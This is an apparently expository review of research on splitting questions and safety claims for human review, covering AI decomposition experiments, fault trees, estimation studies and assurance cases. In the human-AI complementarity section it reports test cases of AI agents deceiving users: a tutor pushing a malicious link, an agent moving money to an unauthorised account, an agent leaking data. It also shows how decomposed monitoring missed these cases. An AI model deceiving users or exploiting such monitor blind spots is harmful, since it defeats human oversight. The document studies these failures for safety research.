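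Unlike the film experiment, this one measured success on examples set aside from development, so the gains don't come only from settings fitted to the development examples. But it tested how well people design a split when they can see the answers, not how well they judge a claim when they don't know whether it is true. Most of the improvement came from helping the models use long texts, which may matter less for models that already read them well. Reppert and colleagues also cite a finding that language models of the time got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered all the sub-questions correctly, an error the judges of the banned film could also make.

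Ought (2023) announced in September that it had turned Elicit into a separate company and transferred most of its staff there. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

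## Experiments in which people and AI share the sub-questions

In Ought's film experiment, people wrote every argument and judged every step. Giving some of this work to a language model makes large question trees practical and lets people concentrate where they are most needed. But if the model also writes the sub-questions, people may never see the ones it left out.

### Summarising a book in pieces

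In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels without asking anyone to read a whole novel during training. The books averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each section, then summarised groups of summaries until one remained. Paid raters compared pairs of summaries at each level. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the lowest level was a set of other summaries. Getting feedback on undivided books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

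The researchers then made a comparison that Ought's experiment lacked. For each of 40 popular books from 2020, two people read the whole book and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its summaries were significantly worse on average than those written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the single steps, because errors from every level accumulated.

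Some errors came from missing context. Shown only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for the heroine's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with themes such as growing resentment, where each sign is too small to be included in a section summary. Ought had already run into the same problem with scattered clues in film reviews. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so it no longer has to be split up for them, but a person checking their summary still can't read the novel in a few minutes.

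### Hiding the original question

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model do all the splitting and answering. For example, the model split the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore into two questions about when each band formed. It answered each in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. The researchers wanted the model's written reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, so that people could check it.

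This method answered 82% of 1,200 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 86% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But its final answers depended more on the written steps. When the researchers inserted a mistake into a step and let the model continue from there, the answer changed for 34% of questions, compared with 10% for ordinary reasoning. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9 points, compared with 21 points for ordinary reasoning.

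In a third version, the model again wrote and answered sub-questions, but did everything in one context where it could see the user's suggestion. Its accuracy was normally 86% but fell by 29 points when the suggestion was wrong. So the protection seems to have come from hiding the original question rather than from the question-and-answer format. But hiding it also caused problems, because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original. Ought's judges, who each saw a single step, faced the same trade-off.

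### Sending the uncertain parts to people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people could improve a model's answers by taking over the parts it was unsure about. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long stories, expert exams, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The splitting experiment used 191 questions on which the model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence, since human help should matter most there. It had four steps:

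1. GPT-5-mini divided a question into sub-questions, nearly nine on average.
2. It answered each one and gave its confidence from 0 to 1.
3. A person answered every sub-question on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and could override its other answers.
4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

People answered about one in five sub-questions. The 59 participants were online workers, not experts in the subjects, and they could look things up. The researchers used 69 of the 191 questions for tuning and reported results on the other 122. They compared sharing the sub-questions between people and the model with two alternatives: people working unaided, and people who saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In all three conditions, the researchers used the majority answer of about three people.

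| Source of questions | Questions | Correct: people unaided | Correct: people shown two answers | Correct: split question | Correct: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (chains of facts) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
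| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **All** | **122** | **43 (35.2%)** | **47 (38.5%)** | **36 (29.5%)** | **46 (37.7%)** |

Xu and colleagues report that people who shared the sub-questions with AI outscored unaided people by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions). Overall, though, they did worse than unaided people, mostly because of the deception questions. Without those, they answered 36 of 105 questions correctly, and unaided people answered 34.

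The gains also have different causes. FACTS Search questions require several separate facts, such as the year of one event and who held an office in that year. People answered nearly half of the sub-questions, and the combined result was better than that of either unaided people or the model alone. This is the experiment's best evidence that sharing the work can help, though it rests on very few questions.

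On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the sub-questions and the model handled the rest, and the combined score was exactly the same as the model's score alone. The 25-point gain therefore shows that GPT-5-mini could answer questions about long stories better than the participants could, but it provides little evidence about whether people judge small questions better than large ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, smaller questions gave people something specific to look up, but showing them two candidate answers worked equally well.

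On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the number of correct answers fell from six to one. Many of its questions require an expert to satisfy several constraints at once, for example when working out a molecule's structure. On some, GPT-5-mini answered every sub-question with at least 90% confidence, passed none to a person and still got the final answer wrong. The fall may be exaggerated, because the correct option always came first on the screen and people chose the first option unusually often on these questions, which could have raised the unaided score.

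Seeing two candidate answers helped people mainly when the model was right. On those questions, individual accuracy rose from 44% to 61%. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose only from 19% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Splitting questions into sub-questions made no detectable difference in either case. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied less on the model here because they answered sub-questions without seeing its answers, but they also describe the screen as showing the model's proposed answers.

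They also tried choosing between the human's answer and the model's according to how confident each was. Even then, the best combination got 69.3% of a larger set of 952 questions right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

### Questions about gardening

For each deception question, participants had to decide whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The combined answers to the sub-questions were wrong for all 17. Someone tossing a coin would get all 17 wrong only about once in 131,000 attempts, so the combined answers probably either failed to address the question or were systematically wrong.

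The sub-questions GPT-5-mini wrote explain why. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini wrote ten sub-questions about gardening. In another case, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote and answered 14 sub-questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously.

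A split of the gardening conversation along these lines might ask:

- What is the best way to remove the weeds?
- Which groundcover plants would stop them growing back?
- How can the user keep cats off the flower beds?

Perfect answers to these questions would not reveal anything about the tutor's honesty. A better split would ask about what the tutor does:

- What did the user ask for?
- What does the tutor ask the user to do, such as opening a link, running code or giving out an email address?
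- Does the user need to do this to get what they asked for?
- Is the tutor's stated reason true, and does the tutor drop the request if the user hesitates?
- Does the tutor do anything else that an honest tutor would have no reason to do?

The recombination rule could be to flag the tutor as suspicious if the tutor presses an unnecessary request or gives a false reason for one, or if the answer to the last question is "yes". The first four questions cover a familiar kind of trick. The last question is broad and almost as hard as the original question, but without it the split would miss any trick that the person who wrote the questions hadn't thought of. Whoever answers the last question needs to read the whole conversation.

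The 0.8 threshold did not protect against the poor split, because it applies to the model's confidence in its answer to each sub-question, and the model was confident in its answers about weeds. Only 4% of the sub-questions for Hidden Agenda and 2% of those for SHADE-Arena went to people. Low confidence can signal that a leaf question is hard, but it can't reveal a coverage gap, because the model gives no answer to a sub-question that was never asked.

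Some logic puzzles failed in a similar way. Suppose each of three people either always lies or always tells the truth. Anna says that Ben is lying, Ben says that Carla is lying, and Carla says that Anna and Ben are both lying. In puzzles like this, GPT-5-mini wrote sub-questions that translated each statement into formal logic, and answered them with complete confidence. But it wrote no sub-question about which combination of liars and truth-tellers fits all the statements, which left that step to the final recombination.

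The puzzle can be split into two sub-questions, one for the case where Anna is truthful and one for the case where she is lying. If Anna is truthful, Ben is lying, so Carla is truthful, but Carla says that Anna is lying, which is a contradiction. If Anna is lying, Ben is truthful and Carla is lying, which fits all three statements. Answering both sub-questions settles the puzzle, and a person can check either answer on paper.

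Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write sub-questions about the assistant's conduct when the task is to detect deception. Another option is to show people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They would also limit each split to five or six sub-questions and require one of them to contain the step that decides the answer. This requirement would help only if the model can recognise that step.

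### A revised split and a new problem

In a follow-up reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to keep the sub-questions tied to the purpose of the check. The model, now Gemini 3 Flash, first stated the overall objective and explained why each sub-question mattered to it. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the others blank. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a result for people to review.

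Across 3,957 questions from eight sources, the majority answer was right 64.5% of the time with splitting and 62.5% without it. Accuracy on deception did not collapse again. On SHADE-Arena, individual accuracy rose from 56% to 69%, but some of the SHADE-Arena answer key is doubtful. The researchers found a transcript that the key apparently counted as innocent, even though the agent did leak data, as the model's output had stated.

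Although people's overall accuracy rose slightly, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself. On questions Gemini got right, it rose by 11.5 points. People had begun to make the model's mistakes, which is a serious weakness if their job is to catch them. In one task, people judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Among unsafe instructions that spelled out the objects and actions involved, majority votes rejected 89.7% without help but only 84.9% with splitting, so the share wrongly passed rose from about 10% to 15%.

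The pre-filled answers may be part of the reason. In one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the sub-answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. In another task, people chose the better of two chatbot replies. For one pair, the model's sub-questions were which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and it filled in the same reply for both. The second sub-question repeated the original question, so people were shown the model's answer to the whole task. All three people who saw these sub-answers agreed with the model, while all three who worked unaided chose the other reply.

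Splitting a question can also lead people to different wrong answers. In one example, the question was which Danish film director was born 24 years after an unnamed musician and 60 years after an unnamed producer. Three people each started from a different pre-filled name and date, and each arrived at a different wrong director. The model had found the right director when it answered the question without splitting it.

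That question came from FACTS Search, where splitting had looked most promising in the earlier experiment. This time, on 240 test questions, the majority was right 76.7% of the time with splitting and 80.4% without it. The model could not search the web while preparing its sub-answers, which may explain the difference. The two experiments also used different models, and the earlier one used only questions on which the model had low confidence.

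Xu and colleagues had concluded that splitting helps when a task consists of independent parts and hurts when someone has to consider everything together or needs expert knowledge. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, saying it "remains open" which tasks can usefully be divided and how to keep the purpose of the check in view when dividing them. The result on FACTS Search supports their caution, because even questions made of separate facts did not reliably benefit from splitting. Shi and colleagues' comparisons are observational, since their records don't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random.

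### Matching evidence to each part of a claim

Automated fact-checkers often split claims too. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. It splits this into one claim about the purchases and another about their purpose, and counts the original as fully supported only if both are.

Results from such systems conflict. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two systems that gained accuracy from splitting, but also cites work in which splitting claims too finely did harm. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites findings that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones, and that trivial sub-claims can inflate scores. For example, a checker could confirm that the company exists and that startups are businesses, and score two out of two without learning anything about the purchases.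 Trivial sub-questions could similarly mislead a safety committee that counts good answers.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the conflict came from how systems supply evidence. They split 399 claims posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students marked each sub-claim as true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the mark. A language model then judged the original claims. In one version, it was given each sub-claim with its own highlighted sentences. In another, it was given all the evidence for the original claim, repeated after every sub-claim.

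Splitting significantly improved the model's judgements only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence for each sub-claim did not help and often made the judgements worse. The results were similar on two other collections of claims. So the benefit depended on people having already found the right sentences for each part. In a safety review, someone would have to pick out the relevant sentences from test reports, and could easily leave out one that mattered, as happened with the short quotations in Ought's experiment.

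Akhter and colleagues also tested how a model's mistakes in marking sub-claims affect the final verdict. Wrong marks of "true" or "false" did more damage than cautious marks of "unverified". The hospital committee could therefore let its technician answer "not established" as well as "pass" or "fail", and investigate any "not established" answer before switching the robot on.

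## Experiments on missing branches and split estimates

A technician can answer "not established" only if somebody has asked the question. In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring how well people allow for what a list leaves out. They used a kind of split that engineers draw as a diagram.

### Fault trees

A *fault tree* starts from one failure of a system and traces it back to failures of the components, as Andrews and Lunt explain in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*. Symbols called gates show how the causes combine. Any one cause below an OR gate is enough, while all the causes below an AND gate must occur. For example, the hospital robot might run into someone if its brakes fail, or if its scanner and its bumper switch both fail. Engineers can use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident, which here are the brakes alone or the scanner and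 bumper switch together. They can also calculate the accident's probability from the failure rates of the parts.

A fault tree therefore specifies how to recombine the estimates, but the calculation covers only the causes drawn on the tree. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) show a tree for radioactive waste escaping from a salt mine, whose causes include a volcano, a meteorite and a badly sealed shaft. Nobody could compile such a list from records of past escapes, so the analyst has to judge which causes to include.

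### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. Their tree of reasons why a car might not start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

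Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the six named branches removed, and were warned that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. If they had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have given "other" as much as the first group gave to "other" and those three branches combined. For the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, that total was 46.8% (7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1), but the students who saw it gave "other" 14%.

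| Who judged | Branches removed | People | Share given to "other" | Share needed to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Removing large parts of the tree also had little effect on how complete people thought it was. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full one did. This error makes false passes more likely, because a hazard analysis with missing branches makes a system look safer than it is.

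The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about two fifths of the missing share into "other", while the students who saw the same pruned tree moved about a sixth. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh given this difference. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

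The "share needed" comes from other people's estimates, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. Nobody had to accept or reject a car, so the experiment can't provide a rate of false passes. In one respect the task was easier than a real review, because people had a labelled space to remind them of missing causes, which the hospital committee that forgot about fire alarms did not have.

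### Forgotten, relabelled or trusted

Slovic and colleagues summed up their explanation as "out of sight, out of mind". People judge a cause to be common if they can easily think of examples, a habit psychologists call *availability*. When they look at the tree, they think only of the branches it shows.

Hirt and Castellan (1988) proposed instead that people may remember the missing causes but count them under a branch they can see. Someone who finds no battery branch, for instance, might treat a flat battery as a starting problem. A third possibility is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to distinguish the three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

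The original figures fit a mixture of forgetting and relabelling. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, the shares of the other three each grew by 53% to 64%, as expected if people simply spread the 100 delays over the branches they saw. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing, ignition's share more than doubled but mischief's grew by only 43%. People may have counted flat batteries as ignition problems, though with only 26 students the evidence is weak.

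Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Clearer definitions of the branches would help with relabelling, though relabelling may do little harm if somebody still checks the cause under its new label. If people forget causes, reviewers could list their own before they see the tree. If people trust the tree too much, they may need to hear how its author searched for hazards. Fischhoff and colleagues tried adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches, but this had only small effects on people's judgements.

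Relabelling can't explain some omissions in real systems, because a reviewer who trusted the design had no branch for the problem. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

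### Longer lists produce higher estimates

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was shown as two separate branches. To explain such results, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but the longer description brings more evidence to mind, so the event seems more likely.

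In *support theory*, each description has a *support*, a number for how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of H rather than an alternative A is:

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Listing the parts of H usually raises s(H), and therefore its judged probability. Listing the parts of A lowers it.

Suppose two hospitals are considering the same robot, and each will switch it on only if the judged chance of an injury in the first year is below 5%. The first hospital's engineer gives collisions a support of 2, all other injuries 1, and "no injury" 97. The judged chance of an injury is therefore 3/100, or 3%, so the hospital switches the robot on.

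The second hospital's engineer divides "everything else" into trapped fingers, a blocked fire exit, medicine delivered to the wrong ward, and anything else. Each seems to deserve a support of 1. With collisions still at 2 and "no injury" at 97, the judged chance of injury is 6/103, or 5.8%, and the robot fails. Both engineers were honest, both lists covered every possible injury, and neither made an arithmetic mistake.

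We can't tell from support theory which total is closer to the truth. The longer list may remind people of real hazards, but it may also lead them to overestimate rare ones. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They put deaths from botulism at 183, when the true figure was about 2, and deaths from strokes at about 7,100, when it was about 209,000. A committee that adds up separate guesses for 20 rare hazards could therefore easily raise a false alarm.

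People may do somewhat better if they estimate how many robots out of 1,000 would injure someone in a year, rather than the probability that one robot would. Tversky and Koehler found that the estimates for the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Their theory predicts that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that some judgements added up to more than 100% and others to less. A committee therefore can't correct for the length of its list by subtracting a fixed amount.

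### Splitting one number into several

Other experiments compared estimates with correct answers, so they can show whether splitting a question made people more accurate. Participants estimated a number either directly or by estimating several other quantities and multiplying them. For example, to estimate how many pairs of men's trousers a country makes in a year, someone could multiply the number of men in the country by the pairs each buys that year and by the share of those pairs made there.

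Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either whole or split into parts. They found that splitting helped, especially when people knew little about the answer. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, compared five levels of help. The group with the most help received a list of parts and instructions for combining them. Other groups received only the list or had to write their own, and one group received no help.

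In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed both studies and found that splitting worked much less well on easy questions. They measured error as a ratio, so an estimate ten times too high or too low has an error of 10, and a perfect estimate has an error of 1. On six questions from the 1988 study that had very large answers and wide disagreement, splitting cut the typical error from 99 to 3. On five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement, it raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3.

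They then ran a new experiment in which they randomly assigned 280 people to make either direct or split estimates. All the questions except the one about wheat were about the United States.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Average error, direct | Average error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
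| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

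Splitting helped on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, though the gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance. It did worse on three of the four questions with smaller answers, but when MacGregor and Armstrong tested each question separately, only the result for immigrants was clearly worse. The evidence that splitting harms estimates on easy questions therefore depends heavily on that result.

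The question about immigrants shows how a split can go wrong. People disagreed about each part as much as they had about the original question, so splitting it only gave them more hard questions. One part was the population of the United States, a huge number, though the answer to the original question was modest. The typical guess for the population was wrong by a factor of about 2, so most of the 47-fold error must have come from the other parts. Splitting the wheat question cut the error by a factor of more than six, because the answer was hard to picture but the parts were easier to estimate.

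Errors in the parts can also compound. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, but if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

Splitting mainly prevented enormous errors. Only 9% of the split estimates came within 10% of the correct answer, compared with 11% of the direct ones. People had expected 33% and 39% respectively, so those who split the question were slightly less overconfident but still much too confident.

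A hospital that doesn't know whether its robot will meet ten thousand or a million people a year could therefore benefit from splitting that estimate, ideally using looked-up figures where available. The experiment gives less reason to split questions such as whether the brakes stop the robot within two metres, where a small error can hurt someone. Safety engineers also often need very small numbers, such as the chance of a fatal accident. MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help with those too, but all the extreme questions they tested had very large answers.

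Splitting can help with probabilities of ordinary size. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Their answers were more consistent and more accurate when they judged conditional probabilities and a formula combined them than when they judged the probability directly. Combining the judgments seems to have evened out random mistakes and made extreme answers less common.

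### People who write their own split

In most of these estimation studies, the researchers split the questions in advance. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, taught people to do the splitting themselves. For each estimation question, participants saw a wrong answer and had to say whether it was too high or too low. After four questions, they learned to build an estimate from facts they knew or could guess, then used the method on four more.

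Most people wrote a usable split, but their accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, a gain that Lichtenstein and colleagues call "unimpressive in size". Wrong facts in the parts could also seriously bias the result. The hospital committee also has to think of its own sub-questions, so its position is closer to this task than to the wheat question.

Unlike these participants, who mostly worked alone and from memory, the committee's members can look up facts, run tests and ask a fire officer what happens when the alarm sounds. But nobody has an answer key for the hazards of a new robot, or for expert estimates of the risk from AI, whereas estimates of the world's wheat harvest could be checked against an almanac. If everyone on the committee leaves out the same branch, just as Ought's judges overlooked the same missing evidence, their agreement will make the list look more complete than it is.

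## How an assurance case divides a safety claim

Engineers who write assurance cases also have no answer key for their list of what could go wrong. But they must explain in writing why the list and their evidence are enough, so reviewers can challenge their reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s and the two main ways of writing one to the 1990s. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the consultancy Adelard, where Bloomfield works, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

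### An assurance case for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its pump is safe for giving morphine, which can stop a patient's breathing if the dose is too high. The SCSC standard describes a six-step method, taken largely from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, for building the case from the top down:

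1. State the claim, which GSN calls a *goal*.
2. State its *context*, meaning what a reader must know to judge it, such as which version of the pump it covers. The words "acceptably safe" can stay undefined at the top, because the rest of the argument spells out what they mean.
3. Choose a *strategy* for supporting the claim, such as dealing with each hazard in turn.
4. State what the strategy relies on, such as a particular list of hazards.
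5. Write the subclaims that the strategy calls for, and go back to the first step for any that are still too broad to check.
6. When a claim is narrow enough, cite the evidence for it, which GSN calls a *solution*.

The result might look like this:

- G1: The pump is acceptably safe for giving morphine to adults on the hospital's wards.
  - Context: the pump's design documents, with software version 5; the hazard list
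  - Strategy: deal with each hazard on the list
  - G2: The risk of an overdose is acceptably low.
    - Strategy: deal with each way an overdose can happen
    - G3: The pump refuses any rate above the hospital's limit for morphine. Evidence: report on 150 attempts to set a higher rate
    - G4: The pump stops within two seconds if it runs faster than the set rate. Evidence: report on 200 tests of software version 4
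  - G5: The risk of air entering the vein is acceptably low. Evidence: report on tests of the air detector
  - G6: The risk of the infusion stopping unnoticed is acceptably low. Evidence: report on a trial of the alarm on two wards

One item of evidence in this invented case has a deliberate flaw.

In CAE, a goal is called a *claim*, a strategy an *argument* and a solution *evidence*. The arrows in a CAE diagram run up from the evidence to the claim, while those in GSN run down. According to Rushby, CAE users put more effort into justifying each step, which can require a lot of text, while GSN users concentrate on making the structure clear from the diagram.

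Real cases are much larger. Chen, Deng and Du (2023), in *Trusta*, mention that a typical case for an air traffic control system can run to over 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents.

A common mistake is to skip levels. In the SCSC standard's example of a factory press, an author might go straight from "the drive belts have a safety cage" to "the press is acceptably safe". Including the claim in between, that the cage protects operators' hands from the machinery, makes the argument easier to follow and makes it obvious that the cage deals with only one hazard.

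### What each way of dividing tends to miss

The pump's manufacturer could have divided the top claim differently. Each kind of split has its own typical coverage gaps.

| Divide by | Subclaims for the pump | What people may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Overdoses, air in the vein and unnoticed stops are all unlikely | Hazards not on the list, and remedies for one hazard that cause another |
| Component | The motor, software, battery and alarm are each safe | Harm from the way components interact |
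| Life-cycle phase | Design, manufacture, use and repair are each safe | Changes between phases, such as a repair that makes the design tests out of date |
| Operating condition | The pump is safe on mains power and on battery power | Other conditions, and the moment of switching between them |
| Requirement | The pump meets each written requirement | Needs that nobody wrote down |

Bloomfield and Rushby give two conditions for such a split to work. The list must be complete, and the claim must *distribute* over its items, meaning that the claim holds for the whole if it holds for each item. A claim can fail the second condition even when the list of components is complete. For example, each part of the pump might leak a harmless amount of electric current while all the parts together leak enough to hurt a patient.

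Dividing a safety claim by requirement shifts the difficulty to justifying the requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) replaces the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, and calls for a separate argument that those requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Without that argument, the case would cover verification but not validation.

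Engineers can also split a claim in two ways at once. The case for the factory press addresses three hazards, such as the plunger trapping an operator's hands, and separately addresses three sets of regulations and standards. A standard may cover a hazard missing from the engineers' list. But Rushby points out that standards draw on experience with earlier systems, so they may not anticipate the hazards of a new kind of system.

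### The five blocks of Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Dividing a claim is only one of the moves in an argument. By studying real safety cases, the developers of CAE identified five, which they call blocks:

- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, as the pump case does by hazard.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. For example, engineers test one pump in a laboratory and draw a conclusion about the pumps on the wards.
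- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. "The risk of an overdose is acceptably low" might become "fewer than one infusion in a million causes a harmful overdose".
- *Calculation* works out or proves a value. A battery that holds 2,000 milliampere-hours can run a pump that draws 200 milliamperes for ten hours.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim directly to evidence, such as a test report.

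Each block needs a *side claim*, which gives the reason the move is legitimate. For the substitution, the side claim is that the laboratory pump and the ward pumps are alike in every way that matters. For the calculation, one side claim would be that old batteries still hold their full charge, which is probably false. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their outlines to save space, but say that a real case needs to include and justify them.

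Even adding evidence to an assurance case takes care. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so they reword the claim to say that the system passed N successive tests and had no failures outside them.

### Whether every step should be deductive

A step is *deductive* if the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. It is *inductive* if they support the claim strongly but could all be true while the claim is false. In the pump case, the step from G3 and G4 to G2 is inductive, because G3 and G4 do not rule out other causes of an overdose.

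Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step in a finished case to be deductive unless that proves impossible. For G2, the engineers would add the side claim that setting too high a rate and running too fast are the only ways the pump can give an overdose. They would then need evidence for it, such as a hazard analysis. While looking for this evidence, somebody might realise that a nurse could load a syringe of morphine ten times stronger than intended. The pump would run at exactly the right speed and deliver ten times the right dose. The engineers could then add a subclaim:

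- G7: The pump rejects any syringe whose barcode shows the wrong strength. Evidence: report on tests with 300 syringes

They would also have to revise the side claim to cover all three causes. Bloomfield and Rushby would have them mark any remaining doubts about it with another side claim, one that has no evidence and amounts to "something missing here", to remind readers of the gap.

This approach still requires people to judge whether a test report is good enough to establish G4 and whether the evidence for the side claim is sufficient. Rushby wants to confine doubt to these judgements about evidence because reviewers have no clear standard for judging an inductive step. Authors who fear that a step looks weak are tempted to add material "just in case", which lengthens the argument without making it clear whether the step now succeeds.

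The opposing view is that real safety arguments aren't like proofs. The SCSC standard describes them as "generally inductive" and tells reviewers to ask whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion. Its suggested checks include whether the evidence covers the whole conclusion and addresses it directly, and whether apparently separate pieces of evidence share a flaw. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, call the arguments used in aviation "almost uniformly" inductive. They think deduction has a place in engineering, but that ordinary mathematics already handles it well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI also calls for other kinds of reasoning, including statistical reasoning and reasoning by analogy.

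Both sides accept that some doubt will remain, so they mainly disagree about where in the argument to put it. A side claim turns a vague worry about a step into a statement that somebody has to defend, which is an advantage when the main danger is a coverage gap. It sometimes reveals a condition unrelated to a missing item. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), three subclaims about activities imply their parent claim only if the activities follow one another without delay.

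But writing "these are the only causes" does not make people think of causes missing from the list. The students who judged fault trees had a branch labelled "all other problems" and still gave it far too little weight. A reviewer with an affirmation bias may accept the side claim as readily as the rest of the case. In 2015 Rushby called his proposal "radical" and said it remained to be seen whether it was feasible. Five years later, he and Bloomfield reported some success in using the ideas behind it to train engineers and managers, but gave no comparison with inductive cases.

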